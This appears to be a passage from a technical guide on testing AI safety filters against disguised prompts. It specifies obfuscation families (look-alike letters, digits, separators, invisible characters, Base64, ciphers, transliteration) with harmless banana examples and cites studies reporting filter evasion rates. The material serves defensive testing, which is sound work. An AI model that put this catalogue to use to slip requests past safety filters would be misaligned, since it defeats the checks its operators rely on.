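# Formal specification of obfuscated prompt variants for testing safety filters

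## What a safety filter reads and how altered text differs

A safety filter is any component that reads a prompt to an AI assistant, or the assistant's answer, and decides whether to block it. People who want a blocked answer sometimes disguise their request by swapping letters, adding invisible characters or encoding the whole message. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the aim as avoiding detection by people, language model guardrails or other mechanisms. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists encoding and obfuscation as one of seven families of techniques for getting past safeguards. Most of the others, such as persuasion and role play, work through the meaning of a prompt rather than its spelling.

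Formal specification is a method for testing filters against disguised text. The tester starts with an original text, called the seed, and writes a specification that defines exactly which altered strings count as variants of it. The filter then has to handle those variants. In the harmless examples below, an imaginary assistant must not give out banana recipes. Its filter should block "Give me a recipe for banana bread", even when someone alters the letters.

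### Kinds of filter and where they sit

The simplest filter checks the prompt against a word list and blocks it if any listed word matches exactly. A regular expression is a pattern that can match several strings. For example, `[Bb]ananas?` matches the word with a capital or small first letter, with or without a final "s". Both methods take little compute and are easy to inspect, but neither accounts for meaning, so both would block "My son is allergic to banana, which muffins are safe?" along with the recipe request.

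A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested several that count short runs of words or characters and give more weight to runs that are rare in the training texts. A guard model is a language model trained to act as a safety filter. Llama Guard, for instance, is Meta's fine-tuned version of its seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a compact guard model that judges prompt and response in a single pass, and claims results competitive with guard models 23 to 90 times its size. Finally, the assistant itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. The refusal comes from the same model that writes the answers, so a tester cannot examine this safeguard separately.

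Word lists, patterns, classifiers and guard models can check the prompt before it reaches the assistant or check the answer afterwards. NeMo Guardrails, one of the toolkits that *guardscope* (2026) describes, offers checks at both points. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a trend towards hybrids of rule-based filters, classifiers and dedicated moderation models. Cost is one reason to combine them. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, the cheapest fine-tuned guard based on a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) cost 45 times as much per request as a simple classifier running on an ordinary processor. They therefore built a chain that checks the prompt with a regular expression, then a cheap classifier, then a neural model. Each stage blocks the prompt, allows it or passes it on. When attacks came from sources absent from the training data, the cheap classifiers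 confidently judged 72% of them benign, so those prompts never reached the neural model. Testing only the strongest stage would therefore overstate how well the whole chain performs.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) writes the standard arrangement, a filter as a hard gate in front of the assistant, as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the prompt, g for the filter and f for the assistant, the probability of an answer y is

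π(y | x) = 1[g(x) = safe] · f(y | x) + 1[g(x) = harmful] · δ(y)

The bracket 1[…] equals one when the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise, and δ puts all the probability on a fixed refusal. If the filter's verdict is "safe", the user gets whatever the assistant would have written without the filter. Both g and f take the string x as input, but the formula doesn't require them to extract the same content from it. In the advisory arrangement that the paper proposes instead, the guard model's risk label and explanation go in front of the prompt and the assistant sees both when it answers, so a tester has to read the answer to learn whether the safeguard worked.

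### Characters, code points, bytes and tokens

Computers handle text as numbers. Nearly all of them use the Unicode Consortium's standard, whose chapter *General Structure* distinguishes a character, which is an abstract unit of writing, from a glyph, which is the shape on the screen. Each character has a code point, a whole number between 0 and 1,114,111, usually written in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+". The small Latin "a" is U+0061. Letters of different scripts are distinct characters even when they look the same, so the small Cyrillic "а" has its own code point, U+0430. Two characters that look alike but have different code points are homoglyphs.

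To store and transmit text, software converts code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, by far the most common scheme, uses one to four bytes per code point (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while the standard Cyrillic letters take two. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) links this difference to the greater resources needed to process Ukrainian.

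Language models mostly work with tokens, which are coarser units. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with an integer. Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Many are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes, finds the most frequent pair of adjacent units in a body of training text, merges that pair into a new vocabulary unit, and repeats. In Karpathy and Turgutlu's example, three merges shorten the string "aaabdaaabac" from eleven units to five. A common word usually becomes one token or a few, while an unusual string breaks into many.

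MaxMatch is easier to follow by hand. It works from left to right and always takes the longest chunk in the vocabulary. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024), which shows that tokenizers are themselves transducers, uses the word "bananas" as an example. With a toy vocabulary of a, b, n, s, ba, na, ban and bana, MaxMatch cuts it into bana, na and s.

### "Banana" with one Cyrillic letter

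Now replace the second letter of "banana" with its Cyrillic double. The toy vocabulary needs one extra entry, the Cyrillic letter itself.

| Level | Original | One Cyrillic letter |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | banana | bаnana |
| Code points | U+0062 U+0061 U+006E U+0061 U+006E U+0061 | U+0062 U+0430 U+006E U+0061 U+006E U+0061 |
| UTF-8 bytes (hexadecimal) | 62 61 6E 61 6E 61 | 62 D0 B0 6E 61 6E 61 |
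| Tokens (toy vocabulary) | bana, na | b, Cyrillic а, na, na |

In most fonts, a person doesn't notice the swap. The word list compares code points, finds a mismatch at the second position and lets the prompt through, and the regular expression fails for the same reason. A classifier that counts runs of characters loses only some of its evidence. Majhi and colleagues used runs of three to five characters in some of their classifiers. "Banana" contains nine such runs, counting repeats, and three of them (nan, ana and nana) survive the swap. Whether three are enough to flag the prompt depends on the classifier's learned weights and the rest of the prompt.

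The tokenizer now splits the word into four tokens instead of two, and the long chunk "bana" is no longer one of them. Byte-pair encoding is affected in the same way, since a merge rule that joins "b" to "a" cannot apply when that pair is missing. The details vary with the vocabulary. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a Ukrainian word in which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models splits a single letter into two one-byte tokens.

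A word split into several tokens is not by itself a sign of tampering, because language models regularly have to process ordinary words that are split. In *LLM breakdown 1/6*, Cohen found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, encodes "banana" as one token with a space before it and as more than one without the space.

### Why a filter and an assistant can read one string differently

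*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how language models process English words that a tokenizer can represent either whole or in pieces. When a word is split, the model has to rebuild its meaning internally. The experiments use clean splits such as "ta" and "ble", mainly in Llama 2, so they do not prove that a model will recover a word with a foreign letter in it. But they make it plausible that an assistant can answer the banana request even though the word list did not match "banana".

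A word list cannot reconstruct altered text. Two neural models can also read the same prompt differently, starting with how their tokenizers split it. Cohen compares GPT-2 with a version of BERT, a Google model designed for labelling text, that ignores capital letters and spaces. A filter built on that version and an assistant built on GPT-2 would receive different sequences from the same prompt. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) points out that many tokenizers also rewrite text before splitting it. An operator may also put a normalizer, a program that maps altered text back to a standard form, in front of one component and forget the other.

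Altered text can also differ from the text a filter was trained on. The classic account is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's general abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. The paper discusses the assistant's own refusals, but the same reasoning applies to a separate filter trained only on clean text.

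Evidence from Majhi and colleagues is mixed on whether a larger filter closes the gap. They altered their test prompts with number-for-letter swaps, small typing errors and invisible characters, and compared classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a classifier misses attacks and when it raises false alarms. On the altered prompts, LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on an ordinary processor, scored more than 0.26 higher than a fine-tuned version of Gemma, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. On unaltered attacks from unfamiliar sources, all the lightweight classifiers scored below 0.43. So a good result on altered spelling does not carry over to new phrasing, and neither result follows from the size of the model.

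### When a variant matters for testing

Some garbled strings pass a filter without revealing a fault in it. A variant belongs in a test if the request can still be recovered from it, the assistant can act on it, and the correct verdict is the same as for the seed. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. An alteration that leaves the correct verdict unchanged is called label-preserving.

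A tester cannot always recover the seed from an altered prompt. If the rule forbids both banana and papaya recipes, and someone replaces the consonants in the fruit's name with hyphens, "Give me a recipe for -a-a-a cake, the fruit" could have come from either word. The assistant can answer with a recipe for each, and the filter should block the prompt on either reading. If the filter allows it, the tester has found a miss but cannot tell which word was in the seed.

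The assistant may also be unable to act on the altered text. Shifting every letter one place along the alphabet turns "banana" into "cbobob". Anyone who knows the rule can undo it, so a forbidden request altered this way is still forbidden, and "block" remains the correct verdict. A weak assistant, however, may reply that it does not recognize the language. Wei and colleagues put such comprehension failures in a separate class, "unclear", apart from refusals and on-topic replies. A stronger assistant may decode the same text, so a tester has to recheck the assistant's ability to act on it whenever the operator changes the model.

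A changed spelling can change the correct verdict without changing the meaning. Suppose a spelling quiz has a filter that blocks any message revealing the correct spelling of "banana". If a player types "bananna", the intended word is still clear and the assistant can mark the attempt, but the filter should allow the message because it doesn't reveal the correct spelling. More often, the verdict changes because the meaning does. Adding one letter turns "banana" into "bandana", and a recipe filter has no reason to block a question about headscarves.

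Researchers who generate altered test sets by program usually have to assume that altering a prompt doesn't change its correct label. Majhi and colleagues gave each altered copy the label of its original prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a long prompt with a few random typing errors, but it can easily be wrong for a single word, as "bandana" shows.

### What a specification adds to a list of examples

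A team could collect a dozen disguised versions of the word "banana" by hand and run them through the filter. This test may well find a fault within minutes, but if it finds none, the result is hard to interpret because nobody has specified which larger set of variants the dozen represent.

A specification can be a single line: each "a" in "banana" may be Latin or Cyrillic, and nothing else may change. This rule includes the variant with only its last letter swapped and excludes "bandana" and "bananna". Anyone who thinks those two belong can argue for changing the rule. Three positions with two choices each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, the seed and seven altered ones. If a filter blocks five of the seven, the tester can report two misses out of seven, whereas the total in a hand-made list depends on how many examples someone thought of. Applying the rule to every "a" in "Give me a recipe for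 banana bread" yields 32 strings, because that sentence contains five.

The third gain is repeatability. Another auditor can generate the same eight strings next year, run them against a new version of the filter or a competitor's product, and know that any change in the result comes from the filter and not from different examples. A random generator is repeatable only if the tester also keeps its settings and starting value, or saves the output. These gains don't ensure that the specification's boundary is well chosen. A filter can block all seven altered strings and still miss "b4nana", which the specification does not include.

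## Choosing which alterations to test

The tester decides whether an alteration such as "b4nana" belongs in the specification, and another auditor should be able to check the reasons. Three properties are relevant to this choice. If a program can undo the alteration with a fixed rule, the tester can prove that the original request is still in the text. If people can read the altered text, they can judge how the filter should treat it. If honest users write the same way, a filter that always blocks the alteration will block them too.

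### Nine families of alteration

Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish surface obfuscation, which changes characters but leaves the word readable, from token splitting, which splits a word with punctuation or spaces. A specification needs finer categories, because a table of look-alike letters and a list of common typing errors are different rules.

| Family | Harmless example | Can a fixed rule undo it? | Can a person read it? | Do honest users produce it? |
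|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | bаnana, with a Cyrillic second letter | Yes, if the text should be in one script | Yes | Rarely, for instance after switching keyboards |
| Digits for letters | b4n4n4 | Only if the text has no real digits | Yes | Yes, in usernames and chat |
| Inserted separators | b-a-n-a-n-a | Only if the separator has no other use | Yes | Sometimes, to spell a word out |
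| Invisible characters | "banana" with a zero-width space after "ban" | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by copying and pasting |
| Case and spacing | BaNaNa, ban ana | Case mostly, spacing often not | Yes | All the time |
| Misspelling | bananna | No | Usually | All the time |
| Transliteration | kola, for the Bangla word কলা | Depends on the scheme | Yes, if they know the language | Yes, in many languages |
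| Standard encodings | YmFuYW5h (Base64) | Yes, exactly | No | Mostly programmers |
| Simple ciphers | cbobob | Yes, if the rule is known | Only with effort | Rarely, in puzzles |

Many of the answers in the third column depend on the rest of the text. A program that turns every "4" back into "a" restores "b4n4n4", but it also turns "4 bananas" into "a bananas". Deleting hyphens restores "b-a-n-a-n-a" but also turns "sugar-free" into "sugarfree". Deleting invisible characters is safe in most English text but can damage Persian text, which uses one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, inside ordinary words. Lowercasing everything turns "BaNaNa" back into "banana" but makes "US" identical to "us".

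Misspelling has no fixed inverse, since a program needs a dictionary and often the context to guess the intended word. Transliteration, which writes a word in another script, can also lose information. For example, the Bangla words for banana and cola (কোলা) can both become "kola" in Latin letters.

Encodings and ciphers, by contrast, are hard for people to read but can be reversed exactly. Base64, for example, represents any sequence of bytes with 64 printable characters. Few people can read "YmFuYW5h", but any programmer can decode it to "banana". A program can therefore check that these variants preserve the original text, even though a human reader can't.

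### What the filter should do with a variant

A tester who has chosen the alterations still needs the correct verdict for every variant, and labelling thousands of strings by hand is expensive. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, gets around this by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication over two or more inputs of a program f:

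Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the relation Rₒ should hold between the outputs. Two inputs are enough to test a safety filter g this way. If x′ is a permitted variant of the seed x, then g(x′) should equal g(x). A filter that blocks "Give me a recipe for banana bread" but allows the same sentence with "b4nana" violates the relation, and a program can detect this without interpreting either prompt.

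The two verdicts can agree and both be wrong. For example, a filter that allows every prompt satisfies the relation. The consistency score in *MrGuard* (2025), the fraction of prompts that receive the same safety verdict in English and in another language, has the same limitation. A tester therefore needs seeds whose correct verdict is known, and should report how many of them the filter classifies correctly before any alteration.

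The relation also assumes that the transformation is label-preserving, which is not the same as preserving the meaning. In the spelling quiz, "bananna" kept the meaning but changed the correct verdict. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) includes a transformation with the reverse effect, which replaces the social group that a prompt mentions. This changes the meaning, but if a prompt is an abusive request about one group, a model should also refuse it about another. Whether a transformation is label-preserving therefore depends on the policy and the set of seeds, so a tester has to name both.

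### MTTM and the alterations people actually use

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to content moderation software, which online platforms use to filter abuse, spam and pornography. They first looked for alterations in messages people had written, rather than inventing their own. They drew 2,000 messages from four collections: English tweets, text-message spam reported on a British forum, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive Chinese sentences. Three annotators labelled each message, and the majority label was used. By their count, 1,476 messages were toxic, and writers had altered 121 of those to get past a filter.

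The researchers derived eleven metamorphic relations from these 121 messages. Each relation specifies a different alteration and requires the altered message to get the same label as the original. The examples below are harmless substitutes for those in the paper.

| Level | Alteration | Harmless example | Share of the 121 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Look-alike substitution | bαnana, with a Greek alpha | 12.3% |
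| Character | Splitting one letter into two | banana vvaffle | 5.0% |
| Character | Merging two letters into one | bumt banana, for "burnt" | 0.8% |
| Character | Inserted characters | b*anana, bananaaa | 13.2% |
| Character | Masking | b*nana | 7.4% |
| Character | Swapping letters | bnaana | 4.1% |
| Word | Switching language | plátano | 14.9% |
| Word | Sound-alike substitution | banana bread flower, for "flour" | 36.4% |
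| Word | Abbreviation | BB, for "banana bread" | 15.7% |
| Word | Splitting a word | ban ana | 6.6% |
| Sentence | Surrounding harmless text | a banana request inside a weather report | 2.5% |

The shares add up to 118.9%, presumably because some messages contained more than one alteration. The sample is also small, with 0.8% representing just one of 121 messages. Still, the ranking suggests that testing only homoglyphs would miss common alterations, since look-alike characters appeared in about an eighth of the altered messages and sound-alike words in more than a third. Sound-alike words may be so common largely because many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, but the published shares do not separate the two languages.

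Wang and colleagues tested three commercial products (Google Jigsaw's Perspective, Baidu AI Cloud and Huawei Cloud) and two BERT-based research classifiers, one for abuse and one for spam. They ran the original messages first and discarded any that the system under test did not flag. In the remaining messages, they altered words that are common in toxic messages and rare in general text, then ran the messages again. Their error finding rate is the share of generated variants that the system labelled non-toxic.

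The highest rate for any one alteration was 83.9% for Google's product, 82.5% for Huawei's and 91.2% for the research classifiers. For Baidu's product, the abstract gives 51%, but the detailed results include a value of 52.2%. The same systems did far better on other alterations. All of them caught every variant made by merging letters, and two of the commercial products caught every word split by a space. The researchers suggest that commercial software removes unusual symbols before classifying a message, and they cite a Baidu patent that describes such a step.

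Their figures for inserted characters fit that explanation. On two of the commercial products, inserted punctuation caused errors in at most 2.2% of variants, depending on the type of content, while inserted letters caused errors in 12.1% to 63.5%. A specification that treats "inserted characters" as one transformation would average these error rates and hide the products' weakness to inserted letters.

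The error rates exclude toxic messages that the filter missed before any alteration, so they measure only the failures that alteration adds. Google's product flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages but only 168 of 537 pornographic ones. Its error rates for pornography therefore describe less than a third of the original pornographic messages.

To check that the variants were still toxic, two annotators rated 100 variants of each alteration on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism, or how plausible it was that a real user would write that way. The annotators saw one sentence at a time in shuffled order, so the original could not help them decode its variant. An average over eleven alterations can still hide one that often destroys the meaning, so a tester should report the ratings for each alteration separately.

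Finally, the researchers added 300 missed variants to the training data of a BERT abuse classifier. Before retraining, its error rates ranged from 12.0% to 81.4%, depending on the alteration. Afterwards none exceeded 5.9%, and accuracy on unaltered text fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. However, the retrained classifier was tested on the same kinds of alteration it had just learned from, and every added example was toxic, so it may have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. Testing it on harmless messages with the same alterations would have shown whether it had.

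### What later work changed

Cho and colleagues placed MTTM's relations in a much larger catalogue. They screened 1,024 papers, selected 44 and extracted 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. The researchers inspected 937 violations by hand, and their summary gives a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, which leaves unclear whether roughly 40% or 60% were false alarms. Either figure is too high for a tester to count violations as faults without inspecting them.

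A genuine violation is also hard to trace to its cause. In conventional software, a failing test leads a programmer to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that with a language model, the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters and in training data that the tester never saw. Applying one narrow transformation at a time helps narrow the search. If a filter fails only when Cyrillic letters replace Latin ones, the operator at least knows where to start investigating.

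Work on assistants shows that unchecked counts can greatly overstate how often altered prompts succeed. Moshood and colleagues applied seven transformations to 97 harmful seed prompts and sent the resulting 1,836 variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the seed but complied with the variant. Manual review confirmed only 19 of them (6.1%). Reviewers kept a case only if the variant preserved the seed's harmful intent and the model had actually complied, so the 293 rejected cases include both variants that lost that intent and answers that the classifiers misread as compliance.

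The choice of alterations has also widened, because the reader is now an assistant. Wang and colleagues studied messages that other people had to understand. A forum post in Base64 would have been useless to its writer, and none of the eleven relations is an encoding or a cipher. An assistant, however, may decode such text and answer it. For a filter in front of an assistant, an alteration therefore no longer has to be readable by a person to be included, though readability is convenient for the tester.

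### A shared catalogue, and a judge that misreads it

Two studies may both report results on "typos" but apply different edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool from IBM Research that addresses this problem. The tool offers 68 named transformations in 11 families. The user supplies a text, the name of a transformation, its settings and a starting value for any random choices. The same inputs always produce the same string, unless the transformation relies on a language model.

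One family leaves the text unchanged as a reference. Others change the words, the layout or the padding at the start and end, or swap equivalent notations such as date formats. The character family has eleven entries, including homoglyphs, digits for letters, zero-width spaces, full-width letters, added accents, dropped vowels and several changes of case. Paraphrases are generated by language models, so they need to be treated differently from string rules.

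Tran marks a transformation as in scope if it is a natural change to the surface of a text, preserves the meaning and could come from a real user. Homoglyphs qualify even though spoofers use them, because the text reads the same and contains no added instruction. Eight transformations are out of scope, including two that hide instructions in invisible characters, but they remain available for defensive tests. The in-scope rule is a sensible starting point for testing filters, though it was written for measuring how robust a model's answers are to ordinary variation. The character family doesn't include Base64 or a letter-shifting cipher, so a tester who wants those has to add them.

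Tran also used Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, to test whether the transformations preserve meaning, comparing 313 pairs of original and altered texts. On average, the model rated 67% of the in-scope pairs as having the same meaning, compared with 15% of the out-of-scope pairs. The rate was 100% for changes of layout, notation and padding, 74% for word-level changes, and low for character-level changes.

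Tran also measured edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. This helps identify transformations that could score high for preserving meaning only because they hardly change the text. The two measures were only weakly related (rank correlation −0.37), so edit distance adds information that the judge's verdict does not contain.

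Tran attributes the character family's low score to its design, because these transformations deliberately disturb the surface while a reader recovers the same meaning. Tran also takes the low scores as evidence that the judge can discriminate. This is convincing for the out-of-scope transformations, where a hidden instruction changes what the text says, but not for homoglyphs. If a reader recovers the same meaning from a homoglyph variant, the judge is wrong to answer "different meaning".

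The most likely explanation is that the judge has the same weakness as the filters. An alteration that breaks "banana" into unfamiliar tokens for a guard model does so for the judge too. If a tester admits only alterations that such a judge rates above 0.9, doubled spaces would probably stay in and look-alike letters might drop out. The specification could then exclude the alterations that filters most need to be tested on.

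The scores are also too coarse for decisions about a single transformation. Tran's test corpus has six texts, and the paper states that the results do not rank individual transformations. If an alteration is reversible, a tester can undo it and compare the result with the seed, without using a judge. For other alterations, a judge can help sort cases for human review, but its rejection of a variant should not be taken as proof that the meaning has changed.

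### Altered text as ordinary writing

Some text that resembles obfuscation is ordinary writing. Bangla has roughly 250 million speakers, who write it online in its own script, in Latin letters (romanized), and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) put 10,245 prompts into all three forms and tested six language models as safety classifiers on 2,049 of them. The models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in mixed text and 63.4% in romanized text.

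Dedicated guard models were no more stable. PolyGuard passed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in romanized form, and IndicGuard's rate rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3's rate fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, but the share of safe prompts it flagged rose from 1.0% to 19.8%, so it was blocking more romanized text whether or not the text was safe.

Alterations that got more unsafe prompts past a classifier did not always produce more harmful answers. When Kabir and colleagues had the same six models answer the harmful requests, the average compliance rate was 35.8% for Bangla script and 34.0% for romanized text. Four models complied more often with romanized requests, and two complied much less often. Those two also did badly on romanized prompts that were merely offensive, so the researchers suspected that some of their apparent safety came from failing to understand romanized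 text.

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier. When it was trained only on Bangla script, its F1 score, averaged over four levels of severity, was 87.2 out of 100 on that script and 39.4 on romanized text. Training on all three forms raised the romanized score to 84.4. The poor results elsewhere are therefore at least partly due to a gap in training data, which a developer can close.

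Software produced the romanized and mixed prompts behind these figures, and nobody checked them by hand. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, and it merges long and short vowels as well as several consonants. A classifier trained on one program's spellings may do worse on users' spellings, and a tester who includes only one romanization per prompt will not detect the difference. A specification that includes transliteration should therefore permit several spellings of each word, taken where possible from text that people wrote themselves.

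Mixed-language text has a similar problem. The software replaced individual words with translations, often ignoring grammar, so some prompts do not resemble anything a bilingual person would write.

If some of an operator's users write in transliterated text, the specification should include transliteration. The operator cannot simply block such text, so the filter has to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary messages, such as a complaint about a late parcel.

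### Admitting a transformation

Before a transformation enters the specification, the tester can take it through six steps.

1. **Write the rule out in full.** "Digits for letters" is too vague. "Replace any non-empty set of the letters a, e and o with 4, 3 and 0, in the blocked word only" tells another auditor exactly which strings to generate. Inserted letters and inserted punctuation get separate rules.

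2. **Give the reason for including it.** Users may produce the alteration, as in the messages that Wang and colleagues collected, or the assistant may be able to decode it. Record the evidence.

3. **Check that the request is recoverable.** For a reversible rule, undo every variant by program and compare it with the seed. For any other rule, show readers a random sample of variants without the seeds and ask them to write down what each one requests.

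4. **Check the verdict.** Ask people who know the filter's policy to label the sampled variants, again without showing them the seeds. If they find no changed verdict among 100 randomly chosen variants, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05.

5. **Check that the assistant can act on it.** Send harmless requests through the same transformation to the assistant with the filter switched off. If it cannot answer them, keep the transformation in a separate list and try again after the next model update.

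6. **Admit, narrow or reject the rule.** Record the decision together with the policy, the kind of seed and the failures that led to it. After narrowing a rule, repeat the checks on a fresh sample.

A rule that adds one letter anywhere in "banana" makes sense because people often mistype words. Readers will understand "Give me a recipe for bananna bread", and the recipe filter should block it. But the rule also generates "bandana", which the filter should allow. The tester can narrow the rule by excluding results that are other dictionary words, with an exception for forms of the blocked word, such as "bananas".

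## Defining variants with regular expressions and edit distance

A rule in plain English, such as "replace letters with similar digits and put dots or hyphens between them", is ambiguous. One auditor may think a string can contain both alterations, while another allows only one at a time. Regular expressions, lists of transformations with limits on their use, and edit distance can all remove this ambiguity, but they give very different sets of variants for "banana".

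### Strings, languages and automata

*Validating Large Language Models with RELM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2023) gives the standard definitions from formal language theory. An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A string is a sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and Σ* is the set of all such strings. A language is any set of strings from Σ*. Its strings need not be grammatical or meaningful, so {banana, b4nana} is a language with two members. A specification for the seed "banana" is a language that contains the seed and all its permitted variants.

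The choice of alphabet limits which variants a specification can include. If the alphabet Σ has only the 26 lowercase letters, "b4nana" is not a string over Σ, so no specification over Σ can include it. The symbols can be characters, whole words, or a model's tokens.

A regular expression describes a language by combining symbols in three ways: one after another, as a choice (`a|b`), or repeated zero or more times (`a*`). Most software adds abbreviations, such as `[a@4]` for any one of three characters and `?` for something optional. A language is regular if some regular expression describes it. Every finite language is regular, because an expression can list all its strings, separated by `|`. The set of variants is finite, and therefore regular, when the seed is fixed and the number of alterations is bounded.

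A finite automaton is a machine that checks whether a string belongs to a language. It has five parts: a set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of final states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. The automaton reads the string one symbol at a time and accepts it if the last symbol leads to a final state. Regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same languages, and software can convert one into the other. Testers usually write the expression, which is shorter, and a program uses the automaton to count or generate the strings.

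### A set of 13,122 bananas

Suppose a tester wants to cover digits, symbols and separators with these rules:

- The "b" may be b or 8.
- Each "a" may be a, @ or 4, independently of the others.
- Each "n" stays as it is.
- Each of the five gaps between letters may contain nothing, one dot or one hyphen.

As a regular expression, the specification is

`[b8][.-]?[a@4][.-]?n[.-]?[a@4][.-]?n[.-]?[a@4]`

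The automaton needs twelve states. States 0 to 6 record how many letters it has read, with 0 as the start and 6 as the only final state. States 1′ to 5′ record the same count when the last symbol read was a separator. From state 1, for example, the symbols a, @ and 4 lead to state 2, while a dot or hyphen leads to state 1′. From 1′, the only transitions are on a, @ and 4, which also lead to state 2. The automaton rejects the input if it reads a symbol with no listed transition.

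The string "8-an4na" takes the automaton through states 0, 1, 1′, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it is a variant. The string "b--anana" fails at the second hyphen because state 1′ has no transition for it. The string "bandana" fails at the "d".

The number of strings in the language is the product of the number of choices at each position. The letters give 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 54 combinations and the gaps give 3⁵ = 243, so the language has 54 × 243 = 13,122 strings, including "banana" itself. The automaton describes all of them with only 34 transitions.

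The total hides how heavily altered most of the strings are:

| Number of separators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strings | 54 | 540 | 2,160 | 4,320 | 4,320 | 1,728 |

About 79% of the strings in the set have three or more separators. Few people would write "8.@-n.4-n.@", but it counts as much towards the total as "b4nana".

When an automaton is too complicated to count its strings by hand, Kuchnik and colleagues use a matrix A whose entries give the number of transitions from each state to every other. The entries of Aⁿ give the number of paths with n steps. Adding up the paths from the start to a final state for every possible length, here 6 to 11, gives the total number of paths. This equals the number of strings only if each string has exactly one path. If the tester had allowed an optional hyphen after each letter and another before the next one,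 "b-anana" would have two paths and the count would be too high.

An automaton has no memory apart from its current state, so a rule that depends on earlier choices needs extra states. For instance, if a variant can't mix dots with hyphens, the automaton needs separate states for "has used a dot" and "has used a hyphen". The gaps now allow 2⁵ + 2⁵ − 1 = 63 patterns, where the subtraction avoids counting the pattern without separators twice. This shrinks the set to 54 × 63 = 3,402 strings.

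In larger projects, the automaton can become too big. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) describes a benchmark built from templates for structured data. The benchmark excludes 10 templates that regular expressions cannot describe, for example because they allow nested objects, and another 20 whose token automata exceeded 230 states or 7.5 million transitions, which leaves 70. A character-level specification for one word is far smaller, but a tester who converts a long prompt into a token automaton may run into the same problem.

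### Limiting the number of alterations

A tester may prefer lightly altered strings, with at most one changed letter and at most one separator. A regular expression can describe this set, but it has to spell out the permitted combinations and soon becomes hard to read. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, offer a notation that states the limits directly:

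S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

Each T is a transformation, and each δ is the maximum number of times it may be applied. A transformation is a pair (φ, f). The predicate φ, in practice a regular expression, determines which pieces of the text the transformation applies to. The function f takes a matching piece and returns the set of possible replacements.

One of the paper's examples deletes common short words. In "They are at school", φ matches "are" and "at", and f replaces either with nothing. With δ = 1, the set contains the original sentence as well as "They at school" and "They are school". With δ = 2, it also contains "They school".

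For "banana", the tester can define two transformations:

- T_sub matches b or a. It replaces b with 8, and a with @ or 4.
- T_sep matches a letter and replaces it with the same letter followed by a dot or a hyphen.

The specification is then S = {(T_sub, 1), (T_sep, 1)}. The informal rule is "at most one substitution and at most one separator". There are seven possible substitutions (one for the b and two for each a), or eight choices including none. Each of the five gaps can take either of two separators, which gives ten possible insertions, or eleven choices including none. The informal rule therefore seems to give 8 × 11 = 88 combinations.

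Zhang and colleagues' semantics gives a smaller set. A string y belongs to S(x) if it can be produced by taking non-overlapping pieces of the original string x that match the predicates and replacing each with one of its permitted replacements, using no transformation more often than its limit. T_sep treats an insertion as an edit of the character to its left, as Zhang and colleagues do in their tests. The string "8.anana" is therefore not in the set, because T_sub and T_sep would both need to change the same "b".

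The rule removes every string in which the separator directly follows the substituted letter. That letter can be the "b", which has one replacement, or either of the first two a's, which have two replacements each. With a choice of two separators, the rule removes (1 + 2 + 2) × 2 = 10 strings, leaving 88 − 10 = 78.

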